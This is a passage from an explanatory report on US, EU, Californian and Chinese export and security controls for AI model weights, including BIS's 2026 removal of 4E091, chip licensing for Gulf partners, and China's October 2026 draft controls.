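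For a data center in Abu Dhabi, the lab no longer has to worry about whether an Emirati partner counts as the ultimate parent. Even a wholly Emirati company can receive EAR99 weights without a license, provided that the general restrictions do not apply. However, an American company needs a license to send the chips that run those weights. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS restored its earlier license requirement for chips sent to Country Group D:4, a list of countries of missile-proliferation concern that includes the United Arab Emirates.

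BIS can use chip export licenses to require protection for model weights. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved large chip sales to the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain, on condition that both met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can be as strict as those in the 2025 rule, but they apply only to the companies that receive the licenses. A lab that moved its weights to an older Gulf data center and needed no new chips might face no federal security conditions.

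The largest change affects customers headquartered in India. Under the 2025 rule, a developer needed an individual license to install a covered model in an Indian bank's data center, and its application faced a presumption of denial. The developer can now send the weights without a license after checking the bank, its owners and its plans. An Indian software company can also train a model in California and take the weights to Bangalore, and its American cloud provider no longer has to ask about red flag 28.

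The weights remain subject to the EAR in India. The bank would need a license to pass them to a company on the Entity List, for example. BIS does not require the bank to store them securely, so the developer has to require any guards, output limits and inspections by contract. The developer has commercial reasons to ask for them, but it may accept less security than the government would want, because others would suffer some of the harm if a terrorist or foreign army got the model.

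### Proposals to control or protect weights

The Remote Access Security Act, pending in Congress in June 2026, would fill the gap that BIS left for API access by explicitly letting it regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. Mayer Brown treats the bill as evidence that BIS lacks this authority now. With that authority, BIS could require API providers to identify customers or watch for distillation, but the bill would not itself put weights back on the control list.

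A Senate bill that Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced in January 2025 would have banned exports of AI technology to China. Unlike the 2025 rule, it would not have burdened transfers to allies and countries like India, or required exporters to count training operations. However, a ban on direct exports to China would do less to stop a buyer in a third country from losing or reselling the weights.

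Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could define the models it is worried about by their technical characteristics and list them in its 0Y521 series, a temporary category for items that have no suitable entry. BIS used this category in January 2020 for software that automates the analysis of satellite and aerial images, requiring a license for exports to every country except Canada. The same approach could address the weakness of counting operations, for example by covering models that pass a threshold on tests of cyberattack skills, however much computing they took to train. BIS would then need tests that developers could run reliably and not easily cheat on.

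In their letter, the House members asked whether the public could comment on any general control before it took effect. In 2025, BIS invited comments only after it had issued the rule. Earlier comments might have caught some of the errors in the text, such as the three different review policies for license applications. But a dangerous model could leave the country before a rule was ready, so a temporary control may still be useful.

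In his September 2026 Lawfare article, Khawam argues that developers lose control of model weights when they publish them, and that export controls can still work only at the right chokepoints. The 2025 text had a large gap, since a developer could end the control by posting its weights online. The government could try to close this gap by reviewing the most dangerous models before publication, or by limiting the computing power needed to run them afterward, as BIS partly does with its new controls on data centers.

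R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* questions whether software has a chokepoint at all, and argues that export controls work only on physical goods that can be tracked, for example by serial number. This argument is stronger for stolen weight files than for open commercial sales by the few companies that have frontier weights.

In Lawfare in October 2026, Vagle proposed First Amendment protections that would address another weakness of the 2025 text, BIS's broad discretion over license applications.

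The 2025 storage conditions covered only weights held abroad. Some newer laws and proposals would also protect weights in the United States, including the mandatory standards that Mitch and colleagues considered. Congress took a smaller step for military suppliers in the defense authorization act for 2026, which requires the Pentagon to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The framework must address theft.

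California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Reinforcement learning explicitly counts toward that threshold, a point BIS had left unclear in 4E091. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish how they protect the weights of unreleased models. The act sets no minimum level of security, so a company could comply by accurately describing weak protection.

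The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, whether or not they export anything. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the US threshold. An American developer that offers such a model in the EU has to comply even if it keeps the weights in the United States. The word "adequate" leaves more room for judgment than BIS's list of guards, assessors and output limits.

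### China's draft controls

On October 16, 2026, a month before BIS removed 4E091, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not offering access through websites, apps or APIs. A Chinese developer could therefore need permission to install a restricted model in a Singapore data center, but not to serve users in Singapore from servers in China.

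BIS took nearly the same approach in 2025. Both governments controlled where a model is located but let foreign customers use it remotely. Developers can therefore earn money abroad without handing over their weights, but they remain exposed to distillation.

Like BIS, China would exempt technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers. But it would also create a simplified licensing procedure for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer might need approval before first releasing a restricted model. Under the 2025 US rule, an American developer could have published any model without a license. A Chinese approval requirement could affect users outside China, because the best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers.

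China also chose to list particular technologies, while BIS used a single threshold for training operations. A list can cover techniques and engineering knowledge that a rival could use to build its own model, and 4E091 did not cover those. A list may also be easier to target at a specific concern, but officials have to update it as methods change. The Chinese commerce ministry said that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

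Until a final list takes effect, Chinese companies must register exports of the technologies on the proposed list in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A Chinese developer planning to install a restricted model in Singapore in December 2026 therefore has to tell its government beforehand, while an American developer sending EAR99 weights there generally doesn't have to notify the US government.
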